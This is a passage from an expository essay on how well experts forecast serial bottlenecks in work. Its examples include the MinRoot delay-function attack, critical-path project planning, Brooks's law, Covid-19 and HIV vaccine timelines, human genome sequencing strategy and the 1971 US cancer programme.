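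Their first design relied on repeated squaring. It needed a number whose factors nobody knew, and an audit found an attack on the joint procedure for generating one. They then turned to MinRoot. Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari (2022) proposed this design in *MinRoot*, along with weakened versions for others to attack and bounties for some lines of research. It was meant to ensure that no attacker, however many processors it had, could compute the function more than twice as fast as the reference machine.

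MinRoot takes a root in the arithmetic of remainders many times, feeding each result into the next step. Each root is slow to find but quick to check. For example, when dividing by 11, the cube root of 5 is 3, because 3³ = 27 leaves a remainder of 5. Checking this takes two multiplications, but finding it means raising 5 to the seventh power. With numbers of 256 binary digits, as in MinRoot, the power is so large that the usual method takes roughly 250 squarings in a row.

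In 2023, specialists at a three-day workshop found that a single root can be computed in parallel. Their attack adapts index calculus, a method for computing discrete logarithms, and uses the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. Suppose a table already lists the cube roots of 2 and 3 modulo 11, which are 7 and 9. The cube root of 6 is then 7 × 9 = 63, which is 8 modulo 11, and no chain of squarings is needed. Large numbers rarely factor into small primes, but an attacker can multiply the target by many numbers whose roots are known, test all the products at once, and use whichever one factors this way.

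The attack needs about 34 million processors (2²⁵) and about a trillion units of memory (2⁴⁰) to beat one processor on a single root. *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, by Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues, gives no single figure for the gain in speed because it depends on how long the processors take to communicate. The attack is hard to carry out because the processors would have to finish exchanging results before one processor working alone could complete the root. Using larger numbers could in theory also defeat the attack.

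The Ethereum researchers nevertheless took it seriously. They wrote that it refuted the assumption behind MinRoot and two earlier designs, Sloth++ (2018) and VeeDo (2020), that their steps cannot be parallelised. They had judged MinRoot secure because it resisted the standard attacks on hash functions and encryption, but those attacks were not designed to test for delay. Cryptographers had also paid little attention to using huge numbers of processors for a slight gain, because it is so wasteful. In the statement, which followed the 2023 report, the team advised against using verifiable delay functions in Ethereum at that time, but left open whether further research would change its view.

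A commenter under the statement recalled that, at least four years earlier, the cryptographer Dan Bernstein had argued that representing numbers differently would give parallel speed-ups for every such design. The commenter added that a limit of two had never sounded realistic.

### What the outcomes have in common

Karp's ceiling turned out not to limit practical programs. As far as anyone has shown, Rivest was right that nobody would split the chain, but he got the date wrong. MinRoot's steps can be parallelised, contrary to what was believed, although the known shortcut takes so much computing power that it may never matter in practice.

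In the two cryptographic cases, the steps still had to happen in order, but each could be done faster than expected. A forecast of serial depth therefore has to get both the order of the steps and their duration right. Someone planning a series of experiments could be right that each has to wait for the last and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how long the series will take, because more people or better equipment can shorten a single experiment. How much such an error matters depends on what the forecast is used for. LCS35 was an anniversary puzzle, and its early solution gave MIT an occasion to celebrate. MinRoot was supposed to limit attackers to a twofold speed advantage, so even a modest speedup within each step could have ruined it.

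We can learn almost nothing from three cases about how often experts are wrong when they call work serial. Even if the cases were a random sample, two false claims out of three would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere between about 10 and 99 percent. The cases are also well known partly because somebody produced a surprising result, and a puzzle that nobody solves attracts less notice.

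All three were bets that work was serial, so none of them could have revealed a missed bottleneck. Bell's slides record one forecast in the other direction, by researchers in the 1980s who claimed that machines would reach a millionfold parallelism by 2002. Bell lists Sequoia, a supercomputer he dates to 2013, against that forecast, so the parallelism came about eleven years late.

Karp's limit was broken in a little over two years, partly because a prize gave outsiders a reason to try. Few scientific problems carry such a prize, so a mistaken claim that one cannot be split may last longer.

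## How well project planners foresee the longest chain of tasks

Before work starts on a bridge or a missile, project planners routinely list the tasks, work out which must wait for others, and identify the chain they expect to determine the finishing date. Records of how these projects went give more evidence about the accuracy of such forecasts than a few public wagers can, although most of it comes from construction.

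### Finding the chain in a plan

Planners call the longest chain of dependent tasks in a plan the critical path. The chemical company duPont and the computer maker Remington Rand jointly developed a method for finding it. The aim, according to *Critical Path Planning & Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959), was to find out whether a computer could prepare a project's master schedule and revise it when conditions changed. At about the same time, the US Navy's ballistic missile programme produced a similar technique called PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique).

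The table applies the critical path method to a team building a scientific instrument.

| Task | Weeks | Must wait for | Earliest start | Latest start | Spare weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 3 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor | 6 | design | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Housing | 3 | design | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Software | 7 | design | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Assembly | 2 | sensor, housing | 9 | 9 | 0 |
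| Testing | 3 | software, assembly | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The planner first works forwards to find the earliest each task can start. Assembly needs the housing, which is ready in week 6, and the sensor, which is ready in week 9, so it can start in week 9. Continuing in this way, the planner finds that testing ends in week 14. The planner then works backwards from week 14 to find how late each task could start without delaying the end. The gap between a task's earliest and latest start is its spare time, or float. The tasks with no float (design, sensor, assembly and testing) form the critical path. The project contains 24 weeks of work, but its serial depth is 14 weeks.

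PERT allows for uncertain durations. The planner makes an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic estimate of how long each task will take, then averages them, giving the most likely estimate four times the weight of each of the others. Estimates of 4, 5 and 12 weeks for the sensor give (4 + 4 × 5 + 12)/6 = 6 weeks. The planner then uses these averages to find the longest path.

### Why the predicted chain can be wrong

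Suppose the list of tasks is complete and every estimate of average duration is right, but the sensor takes either four or eight weeks, with equal odds, and the software takes either five or nine. Everything else goes to plan.

| Sensor | Software | Project ends | Last to be ready for testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 weeks | 5 weeks | week 12 | sensor branch |
| 4 weeks | 9 weeks | week 15 | software |
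| 8 weeks | 5 weeks | week 16 | sensor branch |
| 8 weeks | 9 weeks | week 16 | sensor branch |

Each branch has a 50 percent chance of being ready by week 11, when testing should start. Testing needs both, so the project has only a 25 percent chance of finishing on time. On average it ends three-quarters of a week late, even though no task is late on average. With ten independent branches, the chance that all are on time falls to about 0.1 percent. Planners call this effect merge bias. It arises because finishing one branch early doesn't help while another is still running. The effect is weaker when the branches share a cause of delay, such as bad weather, because they tend to be late together.

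The software has a week to spare in the plan, but it still sets the finishing date in one outcome out of four. A task's criticality index is the probability that it lies on the longest path. Here the index is 100 percent for design and testing, 75 percent for the sensor and assembly, 25 percent for the software and zero for the housing. In larger plans, planners estimate the index by simulating the project many times with random task durations.

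*A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* noted in the 1960s that the usual PERT calculations lead to optimistic completion dates and misidentified critical paths. According to ENR's *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, the developers of both methods knew and wrote about merge bias. Planners can also estimate its size in advance. In *Critical Duration Index*, González-Cruz, Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues proposed an index that predicts a project's average overrun from the original plan, and tested it on 4,100 artificial projects and 108 real ones. It outperformed the only other index they found in the literature.

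### What happened on real projects

Ballesteros-Pérez, Sanz-Ablanedo and colleagues (2020), in *Duration and cost variability of construction activities*, compared planned and actual task durations in 101 projects. The tasks did not finish late on average, contrary to common belief, but their durations varied widely. In most groups of tasks, a task one standard deviation above the average took at least 1.4 times as long as planned.

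The team also argued that merge bias could explain why 746 road contracts in Florida took on average about 60 percent longer than planned. The latest of three or four independent branches is typically about one standard deviation late, and one standard deviation for civil engineering tasks was almost exactly the size of the Florida overrun. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes that a whole branch has the same relative spread as a single task, but early and late finishes partly cancel out in a branch of many tasks. The tasks also came from different projects than the contracts.

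Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022), in *Activity networks determine project performance*, went further and argued that the critical path becomes irrelevant in complex projects. They work for a scheduling-software firm, and they studied 323 schedules from 77 construction projects, with between 100 and 16,000 tasks in each schedule. Larger schedules had a smaller share of their tasks on the critical path. According to the trend they found, a schedule with 160 times as many tasks has only about three times as many on its critical path.

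They then counted the tasks that ran late enough to push back the end of the project. The share of such tasks did not correlate significantly with a measure of risk along the critical path. It depended more on whether each late task delayed more than one other task, on average. If each task has two successors, for example, projects cross this threshold when more than half of the links between tasks transmit delays. Below the threshold, less than 1 percent of tasks ran late enough to threaten the finishing date, while above it the share reached 15 percent in some projects.

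These results are a good reason to watch more than one path. The critical path is still relevant to serial depth, because a path with few tasks can take longer than any other. Vazquez and colleagues measured how often delays spread using completed tasks, so their threshold is more useful for explaining delays than for forecasting them.

A planner can, however, count how many tasks lie downstream of each one before any work begins. In *Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering project networks*, Santolini, Ellinas and Nicolaides (2020) studied 14 large projects in which between 13 and 47 percent of tasks ran late. In the projects with the most late tasks, the largest departures from plan tended to occur in tasks with many others downstream. A task's departure from plan was also correlated with those of tasks up to four steps down the chain, though some of that correlation may come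 from neighbouring tasks sharing a crew or bad weather.

The critical path also changes during a project. The US Government Accountability Office's *Critical Path Management* tells managers to re-evaluate it after every status update, since tasks finish early, run late or happen out of order. Lorman's *Schedule Analysis*, written for practitioners, calls shifts between updates "quite common" and daily shifts unusual. Counts of these shifts across many projects seem to be scarce. *CPM Stability in Complex Projects and Systems*, a preprint by Yonat and Shohet, simulated five slightly different plans for the same house, with 24 to 26 tasks. When task durations could vary widely, the planned critical path failed to hold in all five.

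### Estimates before the work starts

In *Subjective Time Estimates in Critical Path Planning*, King and Wilson (1967) found little sign that time estimates improved as a task's starting date approached. They studied successive estimates from several contractors on a large systems development project, and also tested whether estimates improved once a task was under way. In *On the Analysis of Critical Path Time Estimating Behavior*, King and co-authors broadly confirmed the earlier conclusions with data from large development projects.

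*The Use of Subjective Probability Estimates in Assessing Project Completion Times* found the same for maintenance work, but the planners changed their estimates more often before starting. It suggests that new construction may be easier to specify in advance. Research is harder to specify than either, so researchers may also revise their estimates often without making them more accurate. Adjusting people's estimates for their past errors may help. A laboratory experiment, *An Experimental Analysis of Network Planning*, found some support for this but was not conclusive.

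These tests all concern how long known tasks take, but a plan can also leave out tasks and dependencies. Jamal, Abdelaty and colleagues compared the original plans for four US road projects with schedules they reconstructed from daily work reports (*Assessment of construction baseline schedule quality in transportation projects*, 2026). One plan omitted eight tasks, which added 22 days, and the project ran 61 days late. That plan also had no links between crushing stone, laying pipe and two kinds of paving work, which the reconstructed schedule put in sequence. Three of the four plans failed a check for a valid critical path.

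Daily reports record the order in which crews worked, but not whether that order was necessary. A contractor with only one crew may do two independent jobs one after the other. Similarly, someone who infers dependencies from the history of a finished research project can mistake a shortage of people for a chain of dependent tasks.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for a family of IBM computers, in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he recalls that a small group of designers wanted to write the system's specification but needed more time than the schedule allowed. The manager of a much larger programming team offered to meet the deadline, and pointed out that his people would otherwise have nothing to do. Brooks gave them the job. The specification was still late and of poorer quality, and Brooks believed that the lack of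 a coherent design made debugging take longer. He had missed a bottleneck, because the work needed a few people who could keep the whole design in mind, and he divided it among many.

Brooks's law, his better-known conclusion, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from colleagues who would otherwise be working, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows quickly, from 10 among five people to 1,225 among fifty. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* contrasts software projects with cleaning hotel rooms, where extra people save time until they get in each other's way.

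Whether newcomers help also depends on how much work remains. Suppose ten programmers have one month of work left, and five recruits contribute nothing in their first month while each takes up half of one colleague's time. The team completes three-quarters of the remaining work that month and finishes about five days late. If four months of work had remained, the same recruits would have saved more than three weeks. The law can therefore hold for a late project even when most of its work is divisible.

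The later tests mostly address different questions. Scholtes and colleagues, in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), measured how much open-source programmers changed the files they worked on, and found that average output per person falls as teams grow. Other researchers had reported that doubling an open-source team multiplies its output by about 2.5, so the result seems to depend on how researchers measure output and which projects they include. Even if output per person falls, a larger team may still finish sooner, because ten people who each work at 70 percent of their former rate do as much as seven people working at the full rate.

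Schweik, English and colleagues, in *Brooks' versus Linus' Law*, found that open-source projects with more programmers were more likely to succeed, and concluded that adding programmers helps. But the same pattern could arise because promising projects attract more programmers. A direct test of Brooks's law would compare late projects that received extra staff with similar late projects that did not.

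### Looking for dependencies beforehand

A design structure matrix is a table that lists the same tasks down the side and across the top. Engineers mark what each task needs from the others. Here is one for a small camera drone.

| Task | Payload | Frame | Motor | Battery | Camera software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payload | – | | | | |
| Frame | × | – | | | |
| Motor | | × | – | × | |
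| Battery | | | × | – | |
| Camera software | × | | | | – |

A mark to the left of the diagonal means that a task needs information from one higher up the list, so the team can work down the list in order. A mark to the right means that it needs information from a later task. Planners reorder the list to remove as many marks on the right as they can. No order removes the one between motor and battery, because the battery's weight affects the choice of motor and the motor's power use affects the choice of battery. The engineers have to choose the two together, or guess one and revise each in turn until they fit. The critical path method cannot represent this circular dependence directly, because a circular chain has no end. The camera software shares no marks with the frame, motor or battery, so the team can work on it at the same time as them.

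The matrix is useful when each engineer knows a part of the project but nobody has put the parts together. It cannot show a dependency that none of them knows about.

Two tasks can overlap even when one needs the other's results. *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997) models when this is worthwhile, based on how early the first task's results settle and how much rework a late change causes in the second. Overlap works best when results settle early and changes cause little rework. If results settle slowly but changes cause little rework, the second team can start from preliminary information and revise its work as updates arrive. If results settle early but changes cause a lot of rework, the first team can finalize its results early and hand them over. When results settle slowly and changes cause a lot of rework, the tasks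 are hard to overlap unless the team can split off some information that settles sooner.

*Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* gives the example of a mould that has to be altered or remade when the product's design changes. Suppose the design takes ten weeks and the mould takes eight, so doing them in sequence takes 18 weeks. If the mould-makers start after week 6 and later design changes add one week of rework, the mould is ready in week 15. If the changes add five weeks, it is ready in week 19, a week later than if they had waited for the finished design.

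A manufacturer that has designed many similar products can estimate both quantities from experience. Drug developers similarly overlapped trial phases of Covid-19 vaccines, accepting the risk of wasted work. A research team trying something for the first time has much less experience to base its estimates on.

### Trying several approaches at once

Planners may also not know which approach will work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation study, Nelson (1959) argued for sometimes trying several at once. The argument is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. It is also stronger if early work can remove much of the uncertainty, because the developer can then drop the weaker approaches before spending heavily on them.

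Suppose each design will cost either $60 million or $100 million to produce, with equal odds, and a $5 million prototype reveals which. The expected total for one design, including its prototype, is $85 million. With two designs, the chance that at least one can be produced for $60 million rises to 75 percent, and the expected total falls to $80 million. A third design leaves the total at $80 million, and a fourth raises it. If prototypes cost $20 million each, a second design is not worth funding.

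Testing several methods at once can save time. Suppose a team has five candidate methods, only one of which works, and needs two years to test each. Testing them one after another takes six years on average, while testing them all at once takes two. The longer wait comes from the team's schedule, so someone would be wrong to call the problem serial just because earlier attempts came one after another. But if the team learns from each failure how to design the next method, the attempts do depend on one another, and starting all five at once loses that benefit.

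### When nobody has the task list

Economists at RAND contrasted building a bridge, which mostly uses existing knowledge, with developing a fighter plane, which requires learning along the way. Only one of the fighters they examined ended up with both the technology and the role originally planned for it. Scientific research is usually more like developing a fighter plane, and often even less predictable.

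Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues found that construction tasks are not late on average, but they excluded tasks that nobody had planned and planned tasks that nobody carried out, because neither has a meaningful ratio of actual to planned duration. The finding therefore covers only tasks that planners had correctly listed. This limits how far it applies to research, where the excluded kinds of task may make up much of the work.

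An omitted task can turn a branch with slack into the longest one. In the instrument project, the housing had three weeks of slack and a criticality index of zero. If it needs an unplanned five-week redesign, assembly cannot start until week 11 and the project ends in week 16, even if everything else goes to plan. A plan that lists only known steps therefore tends to underestimate how long the known method will take, although a better method may still shorten the chain.

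Merge bias carries over to research, since a programme that needs results from several uncertain lines of work has to wait for the last of them. The advice to treat the critical path as a matter of probability and recheck it after each result also carries over. King's findings suggest that teams learn little about how long a task will take by waiting until its start date is near. They may learn more by briefly trying the early steps of each branch that could plausibly turn out to be the longest, including branches that seem to have time to spare.

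## Sequential steps in medicine and biology, foreseen and unforeseen

Vaccine developers can usually foresee the steps ahead of them better than most scientists can. They choose a part of the virus to show the immune system, test the vaccine in animals and then run three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen people. Phase 2 measures the immune response in a few hundred. Phase 3 gives thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and counts how many in each group fall ill. Approval and large-scale manufacturing come last. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* gives 10 to 15 years as the typical time for the whole process. Developers faced the same steps for Covid-19 and HIV, but they had a Covid-19 vaccine sooner than most experts expected and still have no HIV vaccine after forty years.

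### Covid-19 vaccines

China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, according to *Expedited COVID-19 vaccine trials*. On 2 December, 326 days later, British regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. This was the first authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine based on the results of a large trial. Russia had registered a vaccine in August without waiting for such results.

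Several people had made forecasts by then. On 12 May Anthony Fauci, the head of the US government's institute for infectious diseases, said he was cautiously optimistic about an effective vaccine within one or two years, as listed in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues, 2020) reported expert estimates of 12 to 18 months for a fast-tracked vaccine. Practising doctors were more pessimistic. In the survey *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23 percent expected no useful vaccine ever to appear, and 44 percent thought it would take at least a year.

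The most careful record comes from a survey of 28 vaccine experts between 23 June and 5 July 2020. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the experts' median date for a vaccine being available to the general public in the US or Canada was September or October 2021. The survey's senior author told McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* that the experts seemed to regard the summer of 2021 as the best case. Every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021. The experts also saw a 40 percent chance that the first large trial would fail to show efficacy. Pfizer announced a preliminary efficacy of 90 percent on 9 November 2020, but one success doesn't show that 40 percent was too high. Members of the public gave median dates of August 2021 in the US and September in Canada, slightly more accurate than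 the experts' dates, though their individual answers varied far more.

An error of five months is small when vaccines usually take 10 to 15 years to develop. Anyone who assumed that the steps that must be done in sequence need all of that time would have been wrong by about a decade. The first report on the survey, *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020), had warned that past vaccine projects might be a poor guide because the research effort had no precedent.

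Much of the usual sequence in vaccine development turned out to exist for financial reasons. Most candidate vaccines fail, so companies wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next or for large-scale production. In 2020 governments took on much of the financial risk. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on 16 March, while animal tests were still going on, and began phase 3 on 27 July. Pfizer combined phases 2 and 3 in a single trial. Manufacturers made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

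Some steps could not overlap. Pfizer's vaccine needed two doses 21 days apart. US regulators then wanted at least half the volunteers to be observed for two months after the second dose, so that side effects had time to appear. Adding volunteers would not have shortened these two waits, which took about 80 days for a typical volunteer, out of the 137 days between the start of Pfizer's large trial on 27 July and the US authorisation on 11 December.

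Extra volunteers did shorten the wait for infections. A trial ends only when enough people have fallen ill to compare the two groups, and Pfizer's final analysis used 170 cases. Suppose 0.4 percent of people without the vaccine fall ill each month. A placebo group of 20,000 then produces 80 cases a month and needs about two months to reach 160, while a group of 40,000 needs one month. Developers could also shorten the wait by recruiting where the virus was spreading fastest. The wait was therefore largely divisible, although someone looking at the trial plan might have counted it as one more biological delay.

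The 326 days also leave out work that scientists had finished years before. By 2005 they had learned to modify RNA so that the body tolerates it better, and by 2017 they could hold the spike protein of a related coronavirus in the shape that a vaccine needs. IAVI's *40 years of AIDS vaccine research* (2021), a timeline from a non-profit that develops HIV vaccines, credits decades of HIV research with speeding up the Covid-19 vaccines. *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine* describes a fear that a vaccine might make lung disease worse, as some candidates against earlier coronaviruses had done. Developers were lucky that this did not happen. If it had, they would have had to return to the design stage, and the experts' dates might have looked optimistic.

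### HIV vaccines

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years" (McGinnis 1984). AP reported that government scientists at the same press conference said two or three years. Heckler later recalled that her figure had come from Robert Gallo, whose laboratory had identified the virus, and that nobody had known how much trouble the way it replicated would cause.

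This forecast was about when vaccine testing would begin, though people often remember it as a promise of a finished vaccine. It was only moderately wrong. The first official US trial of a preventive vaccine began in August 1987, about sixteen months later than forecast. A French researcher had already injected himself and nine children in Zaire with a candidate vaccine in 1986, without regulatory approval. The forecasters estimated the time to the first known step fairly well, but they did not know how many more steps would follow.

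The science journalist Judith Randal was sceptical of Heckler but made the same mistake. Her column, reprinted in MIT Technology Review's *The Long Fight Ahead* (2010), listed what Heckler had passed over, including weakened or dead strains, animal tests and field trials in people. She added up the steps for an ordinary vaccine and concluded that a vaccine was probably six to eight years away.

Scientists soon knew that HIV differed from most viruses. In *The development of an AIDS vaccine*, Fauci and Fischinger (1988) listed obstacles including the lack of a suitable animal model, the long delay between infection and symptoms, and the existence of multiple strains. They also noted that nobody had identified an immune response that protected infected people. With most viruses, developers can study people who recover and try to produce the same response with a vaccine. With HIV they had no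 such example, so they had to test ideas about protection in large trials. The table draws on IAVI's timeline and Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy*.

| Trial | Outcome known | What it tested | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDSVAX (two trials) | 2003 | A protein from the virus's surface | No protection |
| STEP | 2007 | A modified cold virus, meant to raise T cells | No protection, possibly higher risk for some men |
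| RV144 | 2009 | Two vaccines given in sequence | 31 percent fewer infections |
| HVTN 505 | 2013 | DNA, then a modified cold virus | No protection |
| HVTN 702 | 2020 | A redesigned version of RV144 | No protection |
| AMP | 2021 | Infusions of one antibody that blocks many strains | No better than placebo |
| Imbokodo and Mosaico | 2021 and 2023 | Fragments of several strains | Too little or no protection |

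Scientists had known since the 1980s that HIV varied. They could hardly have learned without trials that a vaccine meant to raise T cells, which kill infected cells, might increase the risk of infection, or that the modest protection in Thailand would not carry over to a redesigned vaccine in South Africa. These lessons came slowly, because each trial took years and some had to wait for others. The Thai trial, RV144, began in 2003 and reported in 2009. Its South African successor started in 2016, and investigators stopped it early in 2020, seventeen years after RV144 began.

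The approach that most researchers now favour came mainly from laboratory work. A few infected people make broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains. Researchers made the first of these in 1994 and found stronger ones from 2009. In 2010 they showed that such antibodies arise only after a long series of mutations in immune cells. In 2013 they worked out the detailed structure of the surface protein that a vaccine would have to imitate. This work did not obviously depend on the failed trials, so some of it could perhaps have started sooner. After STEP failed, the US government held a meeting on moving money from trials to basic discovery, which suggests that funding choices caused part of the delay.

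In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of an HIV vaccine within ten years. AVAC (1998), a report by a campaign group for AIDS vaccines, forecast that the country would miss the goal at the current level of effort, and blamed fear of failure and inadequate work by government and industry. In 2003, 24 leading researchers also argued that the research was too small in scale. Two large programmes followed, one in 2005 worth $300 million and one in 2006 worth $287 million. Twenty years later there is still no vaccine. A long series of steps that had to be done in order would explain this, but nobody knows how far the field would have got without the money.

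In 2026 a study in *Nature* reported a vaccine that led monkeys with ordinary immune systems to make broadly neutralising antibodies. About 44 percent of the animals made them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study*, but Hindustan Times reports that only one reached a protective level. The first dose activates rare immune cells that could develop the ability to make these antibodies. Later doses guide the descendants of those cells through further mutations, so each dose has to wait until the previous one has taken effect. The immune system also tends to concentrate on the parts of the virus that vary most, which limited earlier vaccines, according to aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026). No one has yet tried this approach in a large human trial, which would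 take several years.

### Whether to map the human genome first

In May 1997 *Genome Research* published two articles that disagreed about whether biologists had to map the human genome before sequencing it. The genome has about three billion letters, and machines could then read only 400 or 500 at a time. With or without a map, scientists had to break the DNA into fragments, read them and piece the sequence back together.

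The public Human Genome Project worked clone by clone. Its laboratories copied stretches of 40,000 to 400,000 letters of DNA in bacteria and used known landmarks to find where each stretch belonged. They then shredded, read and reassembled one stretch at a time. *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* (Weber and Myers, 1997) proposed shredding the whole genome at once, reading both ends of a very large number of fragments and using computers to find overlaps.

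The main difficulty is that the genome is full of repeats. Suppose a passage R occurs in two places, once between A and B and once between C and D. A fragment that ends inside R matches both places, so it doesn't show whether A leads to B or to D. A longer fragment with one end in A and the other in B shows that A leads to B, which is why Weber and Myers wanted to read both ends.

They argued that their method would let laboratories begin reading the genome without waiting for a set of mapped clones. On a budget of $130 million a year, they estimated that the clone-by-clone method would finish at the end of 2003. With the same budget, their method would read each part of the genome an average of ten times by about the end of 2000 or slightly before, though filling the gaps would take longer. In each of 100 simulations, the fragments linked up along an entire chromosome.

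Green (1997), in *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun*, replied that the simulation had not assembled anything. It assumed that overlapping fragments would join correctly outside repeats, and it spread the repeats evenly, whereas real ones cluster and can be more than 99.9 percent identical over long distances. Mapping and preparing the clones made up less than a tenth of the cost, so skipping that work would save little. Green also thought mapping would let laboratories divide the work, finish their own clones without coordinating, and find errors early. Under the rival plan, everyone would have to wait for one huge assembly near the end to learn whether it had failed. He doubted that a pilot study could settle the matter, because the problems grow faster than the region being sequenced.

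Celera Genomics, founded in 1998, took up the whole-genome method and hired Myers. It tried the method first on the fruit fly, whose genome is much smaller than the human one. Its sequencing of human DNA then went as fast as Weber and Myers had hoped. *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (Venter and colleagues, 2001) reports that Celera collected 27 million human reads in nine months, enough to cover the genome about five times. *The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001) reports that the effort used 300 sequencing machines.

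The assembly is harder to judge, because Celera had also used the public project's data. It cut that sequence into pieces of 550 letters, enough to cover the sequenced regions almost three times, and mixed them with its own reads. In March 2002, three leaders of the public project challenged Celera's claim to have sequenced the genome by the new method (Weitzman 2002, *Shotgun strategies*). They argued that the pieces overlapped so regularly that a computer could easily reassemble the public sequence and recover the results of the mapping. In 2004 a team including Myers and Celera's founder, Craig Venter, published an assembly from Celera's own reads. Powledge reported in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* that by then the public mouse project had used the method to produce a better draft than the first human one.

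Mapping every clone first was therefore unnecessary for a useful draft. But Weber and Myers's plan still relied on some mapping, since it used more than 30,000 landmarks that others had already placed on the genome. Whether the map had to come first depended partly on how complete the sequence had to be, and the two sides wanted different products. Green wanted a finished sequence with less than one error in 10,000 letters, which Weber and Myers dismissed as an "arbitrary, mythical goal." Long repeats remained a problem for both methods, as Weber and Myers had expected. Scientists read through the last of them only in 2022, with machines that could read much longer stretches.

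### The US cancer programme of 1971

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cure for cancer. He called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the moon. Campaigners had already told him in newspaper advertisements that a cure was close and that only will, money and planning were lacking. Some hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act that December, and the budget of the National Cancer Institute more than tripled by the end of the decade.

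The biologist Sol Spiegelman warned at the time that an all-out effort against cancer would be like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The moon programme's engineers had known the laws of motion before they started, but cancer researchers did not know what made a cell cancerous. In 1976 researchers found that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in the chicken's own cells. In 1982 researchers identified the first mutation that turns a normal human gene into one that drives cancer.

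Chronic myeloid leukaemia shows how long such a chain can be. In 1960 scientists noticed an unusually small chromosome in patients' cells. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that it came from an exchange of material between two chromosomes. During the 1980s others found that the exchange fuses two genes, and that the resulting protein constantly signals the cell to divide. Chemists could then look for a drug to block that protein, and US regulators approved one, imatinib, in 2001. Nobody could have designed this drug in 1971, because its target was unknown.

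The campaigners had missed a bottleneck, but their money was still useful. Some of it went into the study of cancer viruses, which led researchers to the cancer genes. The extra funding could not produce a cure by 1976, but it may have shortened the sequence of steps towards one. Doctors also greatly improved survival in childhood leukaemia by using existing drugs in better combinations, which did not require the genetics. A forecast about "cancer" as a whole therefore combined problems that needed very different numbers of sequential steps.

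### Why famous cases are a poor sample

People retell these stories, like those of the public wagers, because the outcomes were surprising. AVAC's forecast about HIV was correct, but far fewer people remember it than remember Heckler's. This selective retelling can distort the record. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts about which research can go faster, and 20 are wrong. Later writers retell half of the wrong ones and one in twenty of the right ones. Readers then see ten wrong forecasts and four right ones, and may conclude that experts are wrong 71 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent.

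Restricting the sample to solved problems introduces another bias. It would include Covid-19 but leave out HIV, and it would tend to miss the longest chains because those take longest to finish. A fair sample would have to start from a list fixed before the outcomes were known, such as every disease for which a funder supported vaccine research in 1990. Researchers would then follow every problem on the list, including those still unsolved.

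The forecasts would also need to be written down beforehand, in terms that anyone could check later. Metaculus' *Forecasting COVID-19* (2020) describes one such public collection, and the survey by Kane and colleagues is another. The wording matters because Heckler's forecast was sixteen months too early if it meant a vaccine in testing, but more than forty years too early if it meant one in use. Some forecasts depend on conditions that later change. AVAC predicted failure if effort stayed at its 1998 level, and funders then increased it.

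We cannot tell from a date alone what a forecaster thought about sequence. The vaccine experts in 2020 gave dates for three milestones and the odds of two setbacks, but the survey had no question about which steps had to wait for others. The experts may have underestimated how far developers could overlap the trials, expected each trial to take longer, or allowed for a failure that did not happen. A better survey would include questions about whether work on each step could begin before the previous result was in, and how much sooner the project would end with twice as many people.

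To check the answer to the last question, researchers would need to compare projects whose money or staff grew for reasons unrelated to their promise, such as a legislator's personal interest in a disease, with similar projects whose money and staff did not grow. Otherwise the comparison would be skewed, because promising projects attract money just as they attract programmers. Researchers would also need far more cases than the three wagers. Even with 50 forecasts, ten of them wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 34 percent.

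## Mathematics and theory as work for one mind or for many

Many people regard theory as the clearest case of serial work, even though theorists don't have to wait for cells to grow or for trial volunteers to fall ill. Each idea seems to depend on the last, and one person seems to need to hold the whole problem in mind. Soares, for example, has pointed to Einstein and the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. Mathematics is a good field for testing this view because its problems are stated exactly and its journals record who proved what and when.

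### Hilbert's ranking

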